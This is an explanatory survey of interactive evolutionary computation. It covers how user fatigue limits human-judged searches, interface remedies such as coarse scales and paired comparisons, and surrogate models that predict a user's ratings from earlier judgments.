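# User fatigue and surrogate fitness models in interactive evolutionary computation

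## How interactive evolution uses a person to judge candidates

Interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) is a family of search methods in which a computer produces candidates, such as pictures, melodies or hearing-aid settings, and a person judges them. The computer breeds the next batch from the candidates the person preferred, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied or wants to stop. Takagi (2001) surveyed about 250 papers in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* and described IEC as ordinary evolutionary computation with a human user in place of the fitness function, the formula that would otherwise score each candidate. The most common form of IEC is the interactive genetic algorithm.

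Interactive evolution began with computer art and spread into engineering. By 2001 researchers had applied it to designing cars, lighting 3-D graphics, retrieving images and enhancing medical scans. Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, counted 1,267 papers up to 2017. *A comprehensive survey on interactive evolutionary computation* (2024) also lists drug design and choosing investment portfolios as uses.

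Interactive evolution depends on the person's patience. As people judge more candidates, they become less willing, attentive or consistent, which researchers call user fatigue. One response is to use a surrogate model, which is trained on the person's past judgments and then scores new candidates in the person's place.

### Evolutionary search, step by step

An evolutionary search works on a set of candidates called a population. Each candidate has a genotype, the stored description that the program copies and randomly alters, and a phenotype, the picture or sound that the description produces. The person judges candidates by their phenotypes.

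Suppose the candidates are striped pictures, each described by three numbers between 0 and 1 for its colour, brightness and stripe width. The program starts by filling the population with random triples and drawing the pictures. Each picture then needs a fitness, the score or rank that determines which candidates the program keeps and breeds from. If the goal were the darkest picture, a formula could calculate fitness by averaging the brightness of the pixels.

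The program then chooses parents, a step called selection. A common scheme works like a wheel of fortune on which each picture has a slice proportional to its fitness. If four pictures score 8, 4, 3 and 1, the total is 16, so on average the best picture is chosen in half of the spins. The weakest is still chosen in one of every sixteen, so the program does not discard its features at once.

Crossover then mixes the parents' genotypes. If one parent is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and the other is (0.7, 0.3, 0.1), a child that takes each number at random from either parent might be (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), with the colour and stripes of the first parent and the brightness of the second. Crossover can therefore combine good features from separate candidates, but the program needs mutation, a small random change to the copied numbers, to produce values that neither parent has. Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution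 for Computer Graphics*, suggested giving each number a 20 per cent chance of changing, by up to 0.4 in either direction. The child's stripes might then widen from 0.5 to 0.7.

The children form the next population, and each round of judging and breeding is called a generation. The breeding steps use no information about what the pictures are for, so only the fitness values guide the search.

### Goals without a formula

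In many engineering problems, fitness is a measurable error that a computer can calculate as often as the search requires. But nobody can write down the function a listener uses to judge a melody, even though the listener can tell within a few bars whether it works. Takagi's survey describes GenJam, a program that improvises jazz while a listener taps one key for good and another for bad.

Likeness to a remembered face also has no formula, but for a different reason. The target is definite but exists only in a witness's memory, so a program has nothing to measure a candidate against. Witnesses also struggle to describe the face, because people recall facial details badly even though they recognise faces very well. Johnston argued in *Evaluating a New Technique for Improving Eyewitness Identification* that the police kits of the time made matters worse by requiring witnesses to assemble a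 face from separately remembered features, when recognition seems to work partly on the face as a whole.

In three early systems, a person judged the candidates instead of a formula. The biologist Dawkins, in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, recalls the program he wrote for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how cumulative selection can produce complex forms. It drew branching figures called biomorphs, each shaped by nine numerical genes. The screen showed a parent surrounded by fourteen offspring, which the program made by slightly raising or lowering some of the parent's genes. The user clicked on one offspring, which moved to the centre and became the next parent. There was no crossover, since each generation had a single parent, but after enough rounds users still arrived at figures resembling insects and flowers. Takagi traces the IEC research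 of the 1990s back to this program. Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, points out that it divides the creative work, with the computer making all the variations at random and the person only choosing among them.

To get richer pictures than a fixed list of genes allows, Sims used mathematical expressions as genotypes. Each expression turned a pixel's coordinates into a colour. A mutation could change one function into another, such as the absolute value of *x* into the cosine of *x*. It could also wrap an expression inside a new function, or replace part of it with a new random expression. Genotypes could therefore grow, which widened the range of possible pictures. The program showed the population as a grid of images, and the user picked one or two to breed from.

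Caldwell and Johnston (1991) applied interactive evolution to eyewitness evidence in *Tracking a Criminal Suspect Through Face-Space with a Genetic Algorithm*. Johnston's report on the system, FacePrints, describes how it works. A 35-bit string encodes a face, with seven bits for each of five features: hair and forehead, eyes, nose, mouth and chin. Five of the seven bits choose one of 32 versions of the feature, and the other two set its position or spacing. That makes 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, possible faces. The witness sees 20 of them one at a time and rates each from 1 to 9 for any resemblance to the culprit, without having to know what makes it similar. The program picks parents in proportion to the ratings, crosses and mutates their bit strings, and shows 20 new faces. In Johnston's tests with staged crimes on video, independent judges who had only the finished composite picked the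 culprit out of an array more than half the time, provided that the witness had remembered the face well. Results were better for distinctive faces than for ordinary ones.

### Kinds of answer

In FacePrints, the user scores candidates, and most systems that use scores offer a short scale; Pei and Takagi mention five or seven levels. Scores in IEC are rarely absolute, and Pei and Takagi characterise human fitness values as relative, discrete and noisy. People score a candidate against the others in front of them, so a 4 in the second generation may go to a worse picture than a 3 in the ninth. The scale may also be too coarse to record differences between two candidates with the same score. An advantage of relative scoring is that it can still separate later candidates, which would tend to cluster near the top of an absolute scale and leave the search little to select on.

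In a ranking, the user orders the candidates from best to worst instead of giving each one a number. Ranking eight candidates shows which one the user prefers in each of the 28 possible pairs, but not by how much.

Dawkins and Sims asked users only to pick one or two favourites from a set, a two-level judgment (selected or not) that researchers call simulated breeding. Picking one favourite out of eight ranks it above the other seven, which settles seven of the 28 possible pairs. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, also tried asking users for the best and the worst of a small set. With eight candidates, those two choices would settle 13 pairs.

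The simplest judgement to ask for is a choice between two candidates. Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, used this method to evolve soft virtual robots that move "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly", reasoning that it is hard to give an absolute score to something as abstract as a way of moving. Their program draws two robots at random, the judge chooses one, and the winner becomes a parent. This repeats until there are 30 parents for a population of 30. Because no robot receives a fitness value, the researchers could not track progress by plotting fitness, and had to compare robots from the first and last generations after the run was over.

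### The analytical and the synthetic approach

IEC puts the person directly into the loop as a black box, so the search uses the person's answers without needing a theory of where they come from. Takagi calls this the synthetic approach. The alternative, which he calls the analytical approach, is to study how people evaluate, build a model of their evaluation, and let the computer optimise against it. This was the usual approach in artificial intelligence, and it would avoid having to question the person during the search, but nobody can model a personal preference perfectly.

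Takagi describes interactive evolution as linking two spaces. The computer searches a space of parameters (in effect, gene values), while the person senses how far each result is from what they want in a psychological space that nobody can observe. The method tolerates a good deal of error. If the person cannot tell two results apart, both count as equally good, so the search only has to reach a region, not a single point. The person's standards also drift during a session, but Takagi cites simulations, based on measured fluctuations in human judgment, in which this drift had little effect on the search.

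Surrogate models bring the analytical approach back into the synthetic one. In the scheme that Pei and Takagi describe, the person judges the early generations and the program trains a model on those judgments. The model's predictions then replace the person's judgments, which allows a larger population and more generations than a person could evaluate. Such a model is an analysis of the person's preference, which Takagi had contrasted with IEC, and it is open to the same objection that the search optimises the wrong thing wherever the model is wrong. It differs in that the training data come from this person working on this task, and the person is still at the screen and can check the candidates it rates highly.

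Researchers run experiments to test whether a surrogate helps, and many of these experiments use simulated users instead of people. A simulated user is a program that answers in a person's place, based on a preference that the experimenter knows but the algorithm doesn't. Pei and Takagi prefer simulated users for research on algorithms, because statistical comparison takes many runs and a real person's answers are not reliable or repeatable enough.

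The hidden preference is often OneMax, a test problem in which each candidate is a string of zeros and ones and its fitness is the number of ones. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) describes OneMax as the best-studied problem of its kind, equivalent to finding any unknown target string when the only feedback is the number of wrong bits.

### The mismatch in scale

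Quiroz and colleagues note that genetic algorithms usually get good results from large populations over hundreds of generations. A population of 100 over 200 generations requires 20,000 fitness values, which a computer can easily calculate if the formula is quick to compute. Sims put the usual population at 100 to 1,000 or more, but cut his own to between 20 and 40 so that it would fit on a screen. He could also argue that a small population was acceptable because a search for interesting pictures has no single best answer.

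Johnston wrote a simulated witness, SAM, that rated every face exactly by its distance from the culprit's face, and ran it for 20 generations of 20 faces. Those 400 ratings covered about one in every 86 million possible faces, yet the best face reached 96 per cent of the maximum fitness and the population averaged 88 per cent. A search can therefore do well with few ratings when the ratings are exact. Johnston estimated that a real witness would need about an hour to make 400 ratings, and thought this was roughly the most one could expect. At the same pace, the 20,000 judgments of an ordinary run would take 50 hours.

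People can sometimes exceed the typical limit of a few hundred judgments. In the robot study by Miyazaki and colleagues, nine students each made 600 choices, 30 in each of 20 generations, and most of them reported that the repetition was a burden. But even 600 judgments allow little search. On OneMax, one of the easiest test problems, the number of evaluations that simple evolutionary algorithms need grows in proportion to *n* log *n* for a string of *n* bits. For 100 bits, that product is about 460, which is more judgments than Johnston expected from a witness in an hour.

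## User fatigue, how it is measured and how easier questions reduce it

People stop giving useful answers for several reasons, including tiredness and boredom, and IEC researchers tend to call all of them fatigue. Todoroki and Takagi (2000), in *User Interface of an Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Speech Processing*, write that repeating the same operation tires users mentally and physically, and they blame part of this on moving the cursor from one candidate to the next. The people in their experiments heard short spoken sentences through one sound filter after another, and many complained of boredom.

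Frustration has more to do with control. In *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018), 16 volunteers tried to evolve a picture of a particular shoe and then of a particular face, and some disliked having so little control over the program. Comparisons also get harder as a session goes on, because breeding makes the candidates more alike. In *Improvement of Presenting Interface by Predicting the Evaluation Order* (Ohsaki and Takagi, 1998), some of the people who rated drawings of faces said that a very different face among similar ones was easier to rate than a row of similar faces.

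Inconsistent answers are both a cause and an effect of fatigue. *User Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* attributes fatigue to the effort of keeping evaluations consistent with preferences, and warns that a tired user will probably misdirect the search. Todoroki and Takagi add that after many evaluations users lose their sense of what counts as good, and their rating scale becomes imprecise. But users can also have good reason to change their standard. Ohsaki and Takagi suggest that a user judging faces by their eyes may switch to the mouth once most of the faces have similar eyes, which is sensible even though it makes the later scores disagree with the earlier ones.

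Fatigue also harms the search indirectly by forcing it to use small populations. A population of pictures can be no larger than fits on a screen, and a population of sounds no larger than a person can remember. Small populations improve slowly, so the user has to judge more rounds. Takagi and Pallez (2009), in *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, count this slow progress as itself a cause of fatigue.

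### The limit of 10 to 20 generations

Takagi puts the usual maximum for IEC at 10 or 20 generations, and later papers repeat similar figures. The amount of work this involves depends on what the user is asked to do. With 20 candidates per generation, rating every candidate takes 200 to 400 ratings, while picking one favourite per generation takes 10 to 20 choices.

Takagi gives no measurement to support the limit, which looks like a working convention. It may also reflect the tasks as much as the users. He notes that many IEC tasks need few generations because evolutionary search improves quickly at the start and a satisfactory result is enough. Some sessions therefore end because the user has what they wanted.

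Researchers then design their experiments around the convention. Ohsaki and Takagi stopped their participants after five generations to avoid fatigue, but an experiment that ends before people tire can't show when they would have. They report that 20 generations on their face-drawing program took about three hours. If users rated all 20 faces in each generation, that is 400 ratings at about 27 seconds each. Johnston's estimate of an hour for the same number of ratings works out to nine seconds each.

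People do not always tire after a few dozen judgments. In one of Todoroki and Takagi's experiments, each listener gave about 400 ratings a day, over four sessions with a break halfway. Each session had five generations of 20 sounds. Miyazaki and colleagues' students made even more judgments. These were all participants in experiments, and someone using a program for their own purposes might well have given up sooner. Minutes are probably a better unit than generations, since one generation can take a single click or, at the pace Ohsaki and Takagi report, nine minutes of rating.

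### What researchers have measured

Researchers often don't measure fatigue. In *Hyperinteractive Evolutionary Computation*, Bush and Sayama (2011) observe that researchers typically assume fatigue is proportional to the amount of fitness information the user provides. Under that assumption, any interface that requires fewer answers is less tiring by definition.

Bush and Sayama couldn't use this shortcut, because their program didn't collect fitness judgements from users. Users could instead mutate, mix, copy and delete animated swarms of particles whenever they liked. Bush and Sayama had 21 people use this program for five minutes and a conventional one, where users only selected one or two favourites per generation, for another five, then rate both on five-point scales. Median fatigue was 2 for the new program and 1 for the conventional one, a difference that was not statistically significant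 (p = 0.737). Users rated the new program far more controllable (median 5 against 3) and more fun. The fatigue result is weak evidence either way, because hardly anyone was tired after five minutes.

Todoroki and Takagi also used questionnaires, but asked people which of two versions of an interface was less tiring. They timed the sessions too in one of their comparisons. Time is easy to record but a poor substitute for asking, since a user may be quick because the task is easy or because they have stopped caring.

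Researchers can measure a user's consistency by showing the same candidates again. Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki (1996), in *Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation*, had one person rate sets of 20 faces from the first, tenth and twentieth generations of a search, five times each and in shuffled order. The spread of the five scores for a face shows how much the rater's judgment varies, and the pattern was similar for faces from early and late generations. The researchers measured this spread to add realistic noise to a simulated user. It is of little use for measuring fatigue, because the study compared faces from different generations rather than a fresh rater with a tired one. A direct test would have many raters score the same faces at the start and end of a long session. Cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, are another sign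 of inconsistency.

Physiological signals are harder to interpret. Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2007), in *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC*, suggest that a user may be bored when their eyes move between candidates less often, or when they spend less time on each generation. They concede that shorter viewing could equally mean the user is getting close to a good solution. Pei and Takagi discuss using heart rate, blood pressure and breathing to supply fitness values rather than to measure fatigue. In the systems they describe, a program would adjust music or video until the viewer's body reached a target state such as relaxation.

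*From Metrics to Meaning* (2024), a larger study, examined engagement, which is roughly what fatigue reduces. In it, 808 people designed simple two-dimensional cars with an interactive evolutionary program, and 12 more took part in a laboratory study. Some participants saw galleries of suggestions from MAP-Elites, a search method that collects good designs of many kinds. The galleries increased cognitive and behavioural engagement and led to better cars. The study's main warning is that researchers who record only behaviour and design quality miss part of how engaged people are. Inferring fatigue only from clicks or minutes has the same problem.

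### Relieving boredom and steadying the scale

Some remedies change only how the program presents the candidates. Todoroki and Takagi tested three of them on a task in which listeners rated filters for repairing distorted speech. Listeners scored each generation's 20 filters on a five-level scale for how easy the speech was to hear.

The researchers varied the sentence to relieve boredom. Eighteen listeners compared three versions of the program, which used one sentence throughout, a new sentence for each generation, or a different sentence for every filter. They found the program easiest and least tiring to use when the sentence changed once per generation. Changing it for every filter was no easier than never changing it, and listeners thought the final speech sounded worse than with a single sentence. Variety seems to help as long as users can still compare filters on the same sentence.

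The program marked the best filter from the previous generation so that users could replay it as a reference and keep their rating scale steady. Of the 12 people who preferred one version, 11 found the marked version easier and less tiring. Some said they were relieved that they could check what they had earlier thought was good. Nine of the 11 people who noticed a difference also felt that the search had gone better, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

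The last change was to present the sounds one at a time. The program played the next sound as soon as the user entered a score, so users no longer had to move the cursor around a screen of 20 buttons. All nine people who expressed a preference found this less tiring, and sessions took significantly less time. However, users could no longer easily compare sounds, and Todoroki and Takagi warn that this may make the scores less reliable. They had not yet checked whether the search still found equally good filters.

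### Coarser ratings

Takagi points out that nobody can reliably tell a 62 from a 63 on a 100-point scale, and trying to is tiring. A scale with five or seven levels spares users this effort but adds quantisation noise, the error from rounding a judgment to the nearest available score. Suppose a user's true opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each of five levels then covers 20 points, so two candidates almost 20 points apart can receive the same score. The typical rounding error is about 6 points, compared with about 0.3 for 100 levels.

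Ties for the top score also cause a problem for elitism, the practice of copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation so that it isn't lost in breeding. Many programs do this, but if four candidates share the top score, the scores don't show which one to keep.

Takagi and colleagues tested whether coarser rating scales slow the search, using simulated users looking for a target face. They compared a continuous scale with scales of 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 levels, running each search ten times. Over the first 20 generations, the searches approached the target at almost the same rate, and progress with every coarse scale had a correlation above 0.99 with progress on the continuous scale. The researchers also saw little difference between the curves themselves, which matters because two curves can correlate closely even when one stays well above the other. Adding the noise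 they had measured in their one human rater made no important difference. Takagi's survey reports that coarse scales slow a search significantly after several tens or hundreds of generations. Few users would continue that long, but a search that runs on a surrogate might.

The human test compared three versions of a face-drawing program. One showed all the faces together with a 196-level slider. The others showed them one at a time, with either the slider or a five-level scale. Eighteen people used each version for three generations at a time and rated how easy it was to judge the faces and enter scores. When faces appeared one at a time, the five-level scale was significantly easier than the slider. It was not significantly harder than the slider with all the faces in view, so the coarser scale made up for much of the difficulty of judging from memory. However, the trials were short, and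 the researchers asked about ease rather than tiredness.

In a follow-up with ten people, users first gave the faces rough scores, then the program sorted the faces by score and let users fine-tune each score with a slider. They found this significantly easier than using the five-level scale alone, even though it let them make finer distinctions, which suggests that fewer or simpler answers are not always better. Once the faces were sorted, users could adjust each score by comparing the face with its neighbour, which may be easier than scoring it in isolation.

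### Choosing between two candidates

Asking which of two candidates is better removes the need for a rating scale. A knockout tournament can turn these choices into fitness values. With 16 candidates, the user makes eight choices in the first round, then four, two and one, for a total of 15. In general, *n* candidates need *n* − 1 choices, because every choice eliminates one candidate. A candidate's fitness is the number of matches it played.

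A tournament barely reduces the number of answers, since rating the same 16 candidates would take 16 scores. With sounds or films, it may even increase playing time, because each match requires playing two candidates. It does reduce how much the user has to remember, since they never have to keep more than two candidates in mind.

The tournament loses information because it tests only 15 of the 120 possible pairs among sixteen candidates. If the two best candidates meet in the first round, the loser gets the same fitness as the worst candidate. For this reason Takagi considers only the winner's score reliable. In a variant that Takagi and Pallez describe, the user also says how much better the winner of each match is. The champion gets a score of 10, and each loser gets the score of the candidate that beat it minus the stated difference. This puts a strong first-round loser back near the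 top, but it requires the user to give ratings again.

Differential evolution avoids much of this loss because it needs only paired comparisons. Each candidate is a list of numbers, and the program creates a challenger for each one. It takes another candidate, called the base, and adds part of the difference between two others. If the base is (0.5, 0.4) and the other two are (0.3, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.8), their difference is (0.2, −0.2), and adding half of it to the base gives (0.6, 0.3). The program then mixes these numbers with those of the original candidate to produce the challenger. The user compares the original with its challenger, and the better one survives. The program doesn't need to compare results across pairs, as a genetic algorithm does when it chooses parents from the whole population.

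Takagi and Pallez tested this method on simulated users whose hidden preference was a landscape of four overlapping hills. They used populations of 16 and varied the difficulty by describing each candidate with 3, 5, 7 or 10 numbers. On the easiest task, differential evolution became significantly better than an ordinary interactive genetic algorithm and two tournament versions after about 10 generations, or roughly 160 choices at 16 per generation. On the harder tasks this took about 40 generations, or roughly 640 choices. That is twice Takagi's usual maximum number of generations, and more than the 600 choices that most of the students in Miyazaki and colleagues' study found burdensome. For the harder tasks, the argument for using differential evolution therefore has to be that its questions are easier.

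Takagi and Pallez called that benefit obvious and didn't test it. The version they simulated always used the best candidate in the population as the base. Pei and Takagi point out that a real user would have to compare all the candidates to find the best one, which defeats the purpose of asking about pairs. They suggest using the centre of the population instead, along with the average direction in which recent offspring have moved. In simulations this was nearly as fast and required no extra judgments. They also propose comparing three or four candidates at a time, arguing that people can easily remember that many sounds. In 2018 they were still testing whether human users found paired comparison less tiring.

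### Inferring preferences without asking

An eye-tracker records where a person looks on a screen, so a program could in principle estimate fitness without asking the user any questions. Pallez and colleagues assume that the longer a user looks at a candidate, the better it is. Their formula is a weighted sum of the time spent looking at the candidate, the number of times the eyes moved to it, and the average pupil size while looking. They had no theory for setting the weights, which would need to come from experiments.

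Pallez and colleagues did not use an eye-tracker in their own trial because it was too expensive. Instead, users moved a mouse to wherever they were looking, so the trial did not measure pupil size. The task was a visual form of OneMax, in which each string of 24 bits sets a colour and a string of all ones is white. Eight colours appeared around the edge of the screen, and the centre was left empty because eyes tend to drift there. The colours became brighter within nine generations. But users could also click on a favourite colour, which changed how the program calculated its fitness, so the trial doesn't show that looking alone was enough. Pallez and colleagues estimated that the method would at least double the number of generations a user could get through, but they reported no quantitative results.

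The method doesn't show clearly what people prefer. They may stare at a picture because they like it, but also because it is odd, ugly or hard to make out, and a search that rewards staring treats all these cases the same. The candidates also have to be visible side by side, so the method doesn't work for sounds.

Gong, Yao and Yuan use timing less ambitiously. Their users sort candidates into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, so the program only has to infer how good each one is. It calculates this fitness from how long each decision takes. But a decision could also be slow because the user is distracted or tired, so fatigue could directly distort the scores.

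### Freezing the features that are already right

A single score for a whole face can't show that the nose is right. On-line knowledge embedding lets the user tell the program to keep the nose. The program then protects the corresponding genes from crossover and mutation and searches only the remaining ones. In FacePrints, freezing one feature would fix seven bits and cut the number of possible faces by a factor of 128, to about 268 million.

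Takagi and Kishi (1999), in *On-line knowledge embedding for an interactive EC-based montage system*, compared versions of a program that builds faces from six part-images, with and without freezing. According to Takagi's survey, each operation took 30 per cent longer with freezing, because users had to consider the parts as well as the whole and mark the ones they wanted to keep. The search still finished sooner, so it must have needed less than about 77 per cent as many operations. The faces were also significantly closer to the target. In this case, asking users a harder question shortened the session, which is another reason not to equate fatigue with the effort of a single answer.

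Bush and Sayama note that freezing works best when each gene affects the result independently, and they recommend their own program for problems where genes interact. For example, a nose that looks right on a narrow face may look wrong once the face widens, but by then the nose is frozen. In eyewitness work, freezing also brings back some of the feature-by-feature judgment that Johnston criticised in the older police kits.

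### Searching only among plausible images

Users can spend much of their effort judging candidates that nobody would want. Deep Interactive Evolution reduces this waste by using the genes as input to a trained image generator. Bontrager and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. Training continues until the generator's images are hard to tell from real ones. A generator trained on photographs of shoes turns almost any input into something that looks like a shoe.

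The genotype is then the generator's input, a list of 20 numbers. Users see 20 images, select any they want to keep, and set a slider for the strength of mutation. The program fills the next generation with the selected images, crosses between them, and two entirely new images, which give users new features to choose from. Other systems save effort by having users share the work, as on the website Picbreeder, where people continue from pictures others have evolved.

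The 16 volunteers worked for at least 10 generations on each task and then rated how well they had matched the target, giving themselves an average of 3.8 out of 5 for shoes but only 2.2 for faces. Afterwards they chose the best image from a shuffled set of all those they had selected. The chosen image came on average 79 per cent of the way through the session for faces and 56 per cent for shoes. So people were still making progress late in the face sessions, while many had found their shoe within a few generations and spent the rest of the session choosing between nearly identical shoes.

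This suggests that a plausible set of images can shorten a search considerably when the target is easy to reach. But Bontrager and colleagues didn't ask people how tired they were or compare the method with a conventional interactive search, so the result isn't a measurement of fatigue. The volunteers were also told to continue for 10 generations, so we can't tell when they would have stopped by themselves.

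The user can find only images that the generator can draw, so a face unlike any in the training photographs is out of reach however long the search lasts. Even within its range, the generator becomes less reliable as the search goes on, because repeated mutation and crossover push the 20 numbers away from the kind of input used in training. Bontrager and colleagues think this is why older lineages contained more visual flaws. They also advise against using the method for eyewitness evidence without extensive testing, because a stream of realistic faces could alter the witness's memory of the culprit.

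## Models that predict the user's rating

A rating model is a surrogate that learns from the user's scores and predicts a numerical score for one candidate at a time. Some are short formulas that compare new candidates with old ones. Others are neural networks, which researchers were training on users' choices by 1994.

### Similar candidates, similar scores

The simplest rating models assume that a person will give similar scores to similar candidates. Suppose someone using the striped-picture program has rated 20 pictures, and the program then breeds 200 more. It can measure how far each new picture is from the rated ones, predict its score, and show the user only the ten with the highest predicted scores.

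To measure the distance between two pictures, the program takes the difference between each pair of genes, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The predicted score is then an average of the user's earlier scores in which nearer pictures count for more:

predicted score = (s₁/d₁ + s₂/d₂ + …) ÷ (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + …)

Here s₁ is the user's score for the first rated picture, d₁ is that picture's distance from the new one, and so on for the other rated pictures.

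Suppose each picture has three genes, for colour, brightness and stripe width. The user gave 5 to a bright picture, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and 2 to a darker version, (0.2, 0.4, 0.5). A new picture, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), is 0.1 away from the bright picture and 0.4 away from the dark one. Each rating is weighted by 1/d, where d is the distance, so the weights are 10 and 2.5, and the predicted score is (10 × 5 + 2.5 × 2) ÷ 12.5, or 4.4.

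This formula gives all three genes equal weight, but they may not matter equally to the user. Two more candidates might each differ from the bright picture by 0.1 in a single gene, so that one has a slightly different colour and the other has slightly wider stripes. Both are 0.1 from the bright picture and about 0.51 from the dark one, so both get a prediction of 4.5. But the user might dislike the new colour and not notice the wider stripes.

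The program can correct for this by giving colour more weight in the distance. If it multiplies the squared difference in colour by nine, the change of colour counts as 0.3 instead of 0.1. The prediction for that picture falls to 4.0, while the prediction for the picture with wider stripes stays at 4.5. But the program has to work out the right weights from the same few ratings, and those weights may vary. Stripe width hardly matters when the stripes are nearly the same colour as the background, and users may change which features they judge by during a session.

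The distance between two pictures' genes can also be a poor measure of how different the pictures look. In Sims's program, replacing one function in an expression could change the whole image. The alternative is to measure the finished candidates. Quiroz and colleagues did this in earlier work on evolving the layout and colours of software screens, comparing each panel's colours with those of the panel the user had picked. Someone then has to choose which properties to measure, which is easier for colours than for a melody.

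A model that averages scores also can't predict that a new candidate will be better than everything the user has seen, because no choice of weights can make an average higher than the highest score that went into it. A model that copies the score of the nearest rated candidate has the same limit, and it can't rank the promising new candidates. Both kinds of model favour candidates similar to those the user already likes. That may be enough late in a search, but early on the best candidates seen so far may not be very good.

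Several researchers have used the distance between candidates to reduce the number of ratings needed or to make predictions smoother. According to Quiroz and colleagues, Lee and Cho (1999) sorted a large population into clusters of similar candidates and asked for a rating only of the candidate at each cluster's centre. They assigned the other members a fitness based on their distance from the centre. Lee and Cho tested this without real users and found that the larger population improved the search substantially.

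Gu, Tang and Frazer (2006) evolved three-dimensional cartoon faces with a general regression neural network. The network works much like the formula above, averaging earlier answers with weights that shrink as distance grows. A setting called sigma controls how quickly the weights shrink. If sigma is very small, the model copies the nearest answer, and if it is very large, every candidate gets almost the same score. Quiroz and colleagues report that much of the study was about choosing sigma and that only two people used the system.

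### Scoring a hundred candidates from one pick

Quiroz and colleagues reduced the user's part to a single choice. In their method, which they call fitness interpolation, the program shows nine candidates from a population of 100 and the user picks the best one. Every candidate in the population then receives a fitness according to how closely it resembles the pick. For strings of zeros and ones, the formula is:

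fitness of *i* = L − H(b, *i*)

L is the length of the string, b is the user's pick, and H is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. For 100-bit strings, an exact copy of the pick scores 100, and a string that differs from it in 30 positions scores 70.

The researchers tested the method on OneMax with a simulated user who always picked the string with the most ones. At first sight, the method shouldn't work, because it scores a near-copy of a mediocre pick far above the ideal string, which is all ones. The best of nine random strings typically has about 57 ones, so the ideal string differs from that pick in 43 places and scores only 57. An unrelated random string scores about 50.

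The search still improves because the pick changes. A pick with 57 ones pulls the population towards its own bits, so the average number of ones in the population rises above 50. The next nine candidates come from this better population, and the user again picks the best of them. The search works even though the model never identifies the ideal string, because the user corrects the model's direction with each new pick.

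When the program showed the user the nine candidates with the highest predicted fitness and the user picked one per generation, the best string after 20 picks had 70 ones, averaged over 30 runs. An ordinary interactive genetic algorithm with a population of ten did almost as well, but its simulated user rated all ten candidates in each of 20 generations. Quiroz and colleagues therefore claim a tenfold reduction in feedback, from 200 ratings to 20 picks.

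That comparison counts answers and doesn't measure effort. A real user has to look at nine candidates to make each pick, so 20 picks mean looking at 180 candidates instead of 200. Picking a favourite is probably easier than giving nine separate scores, but it is unlikely to be nine times easier. A simulated user doesn't get tired, so the simulation can't measure the difference in fatigue. With sounds, which people have to hear one after another, the time saved could be very small.

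The researchers also let the program breed for several generations between picks, scoring each new population by its resemblance to the last pick. Kamalian and colleagues had already designed micromachines in a similar way. Longer gaps between picks improved the results. When the nine candidates were a random sample of the population, the best string had about 66 ones with a pick every generation, 77 with a pick every fifth generation and 79 with a pick every tenth. The runs ended after 20 picks, so the longer gaps seem to have given the program more breeding per pick without saving the user any picks. A gap of 20 generations brought no further gain, which is consistent with the researchers' warning that a population left too long on one pick converges on it and loses the variety needed for the next.

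Asking for the worst candidate as well as the best was of little use. The fitness then also includes H(w, *i*), the distance from the worst candidate, w. With a pick every generation, this raised the score slightly, from 70 to 71 ones, when the program showed the highest-scoring candidates. With a gap of 20 generations between picks, it lowered the score from 75 to 70. This may be because, at any position where the best and worst candidates have the same bit, a gain in one part of the fitness cancels a loss in the other. The extra answer therefore guides the search only at positions where the two candidates differ, and there are few of these in a population that has nearly converged.

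Inconsistent picks did more harm. Quiroz and colleagues added random errors to the number of ones that the simulated user saw. When the program chose the nine candidates at random, with a gap of ten generations, errors with a standard deviation of one reduced the final score from 79 ones to 76, and a standard deviation of two reduced it to 73. With a standard deviation of five, the searches ended with between about 60 and 65 ones, regardless of the gap or how the program chose the candidates. Random 100-bit strings vary by about five ones, so at this level the simulated user could barely tell a good starting string from a bad one. One bad pick misdirects the whole population because the model uses it to rate all 100 candidates.

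OneMax is also a favourable test for a distance-based model. Each bit contributes equally and independently to fitness, so the problem of colour mattering more than stripe width doesn't arise. Hamming distance can still misrank strings, however. If the user picks 010101, the equally good string 111000 and the better string 101111 each differ from it in four places and score 2. The worse string 010100, which has only two ones, differs in one place and scores 5.

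When Quiroz and colleagues evolved software screens, they combined the user's picks with coded rules of good design, and the rules accounted for much of the improvement. The OneMax experiment shows that picks can guide a search without such rules, but not how well the method works when a preference depends on a few features or on how features combine.

### Neural networks that judge pictures

A neural network can learn from examples which features matter, so it doesn't need a distance formula. In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) tried to replace the person who chose the images in Sims's method with a network that would learn a user's preferences and then, by itself, evolve pleasing images like those from the interactive sessions. They trained five network architectures (arrangements of the connected units that turn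 an image into a score) and reported both successes and shortcomings.

*Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, by Norton, Heath and Ventura, reports that Baluja and colleagues' program saved each image the user selected for breeding as a training example of a good image. The network received every pixel as input. Norton and colleagues describe the result as minimal success, and Baluja and colleagues had themselves pointed to the difficulty of learning from so few examples with so many inputs.

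For example, a colour picture of just 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 numbers, three for each pixel, but a user who selects two pictures in each of 20 generations provides only 40 examples of pictures the user likes. Many rules would fit those 40 examples perfectly, including useless ones that depend on a few pixels in one corner, and the training data doesn't show which rule the user followed.

The pictures the user didn't select are also ambiguous. In simulated breeding, a user may like six pictures but pick only two, or dislike them all and pick the two least bad. If the program treats the selected pictures as liked and the rest as disliked, some of its training examples will be mislabeled even when the user has chosen carefully.

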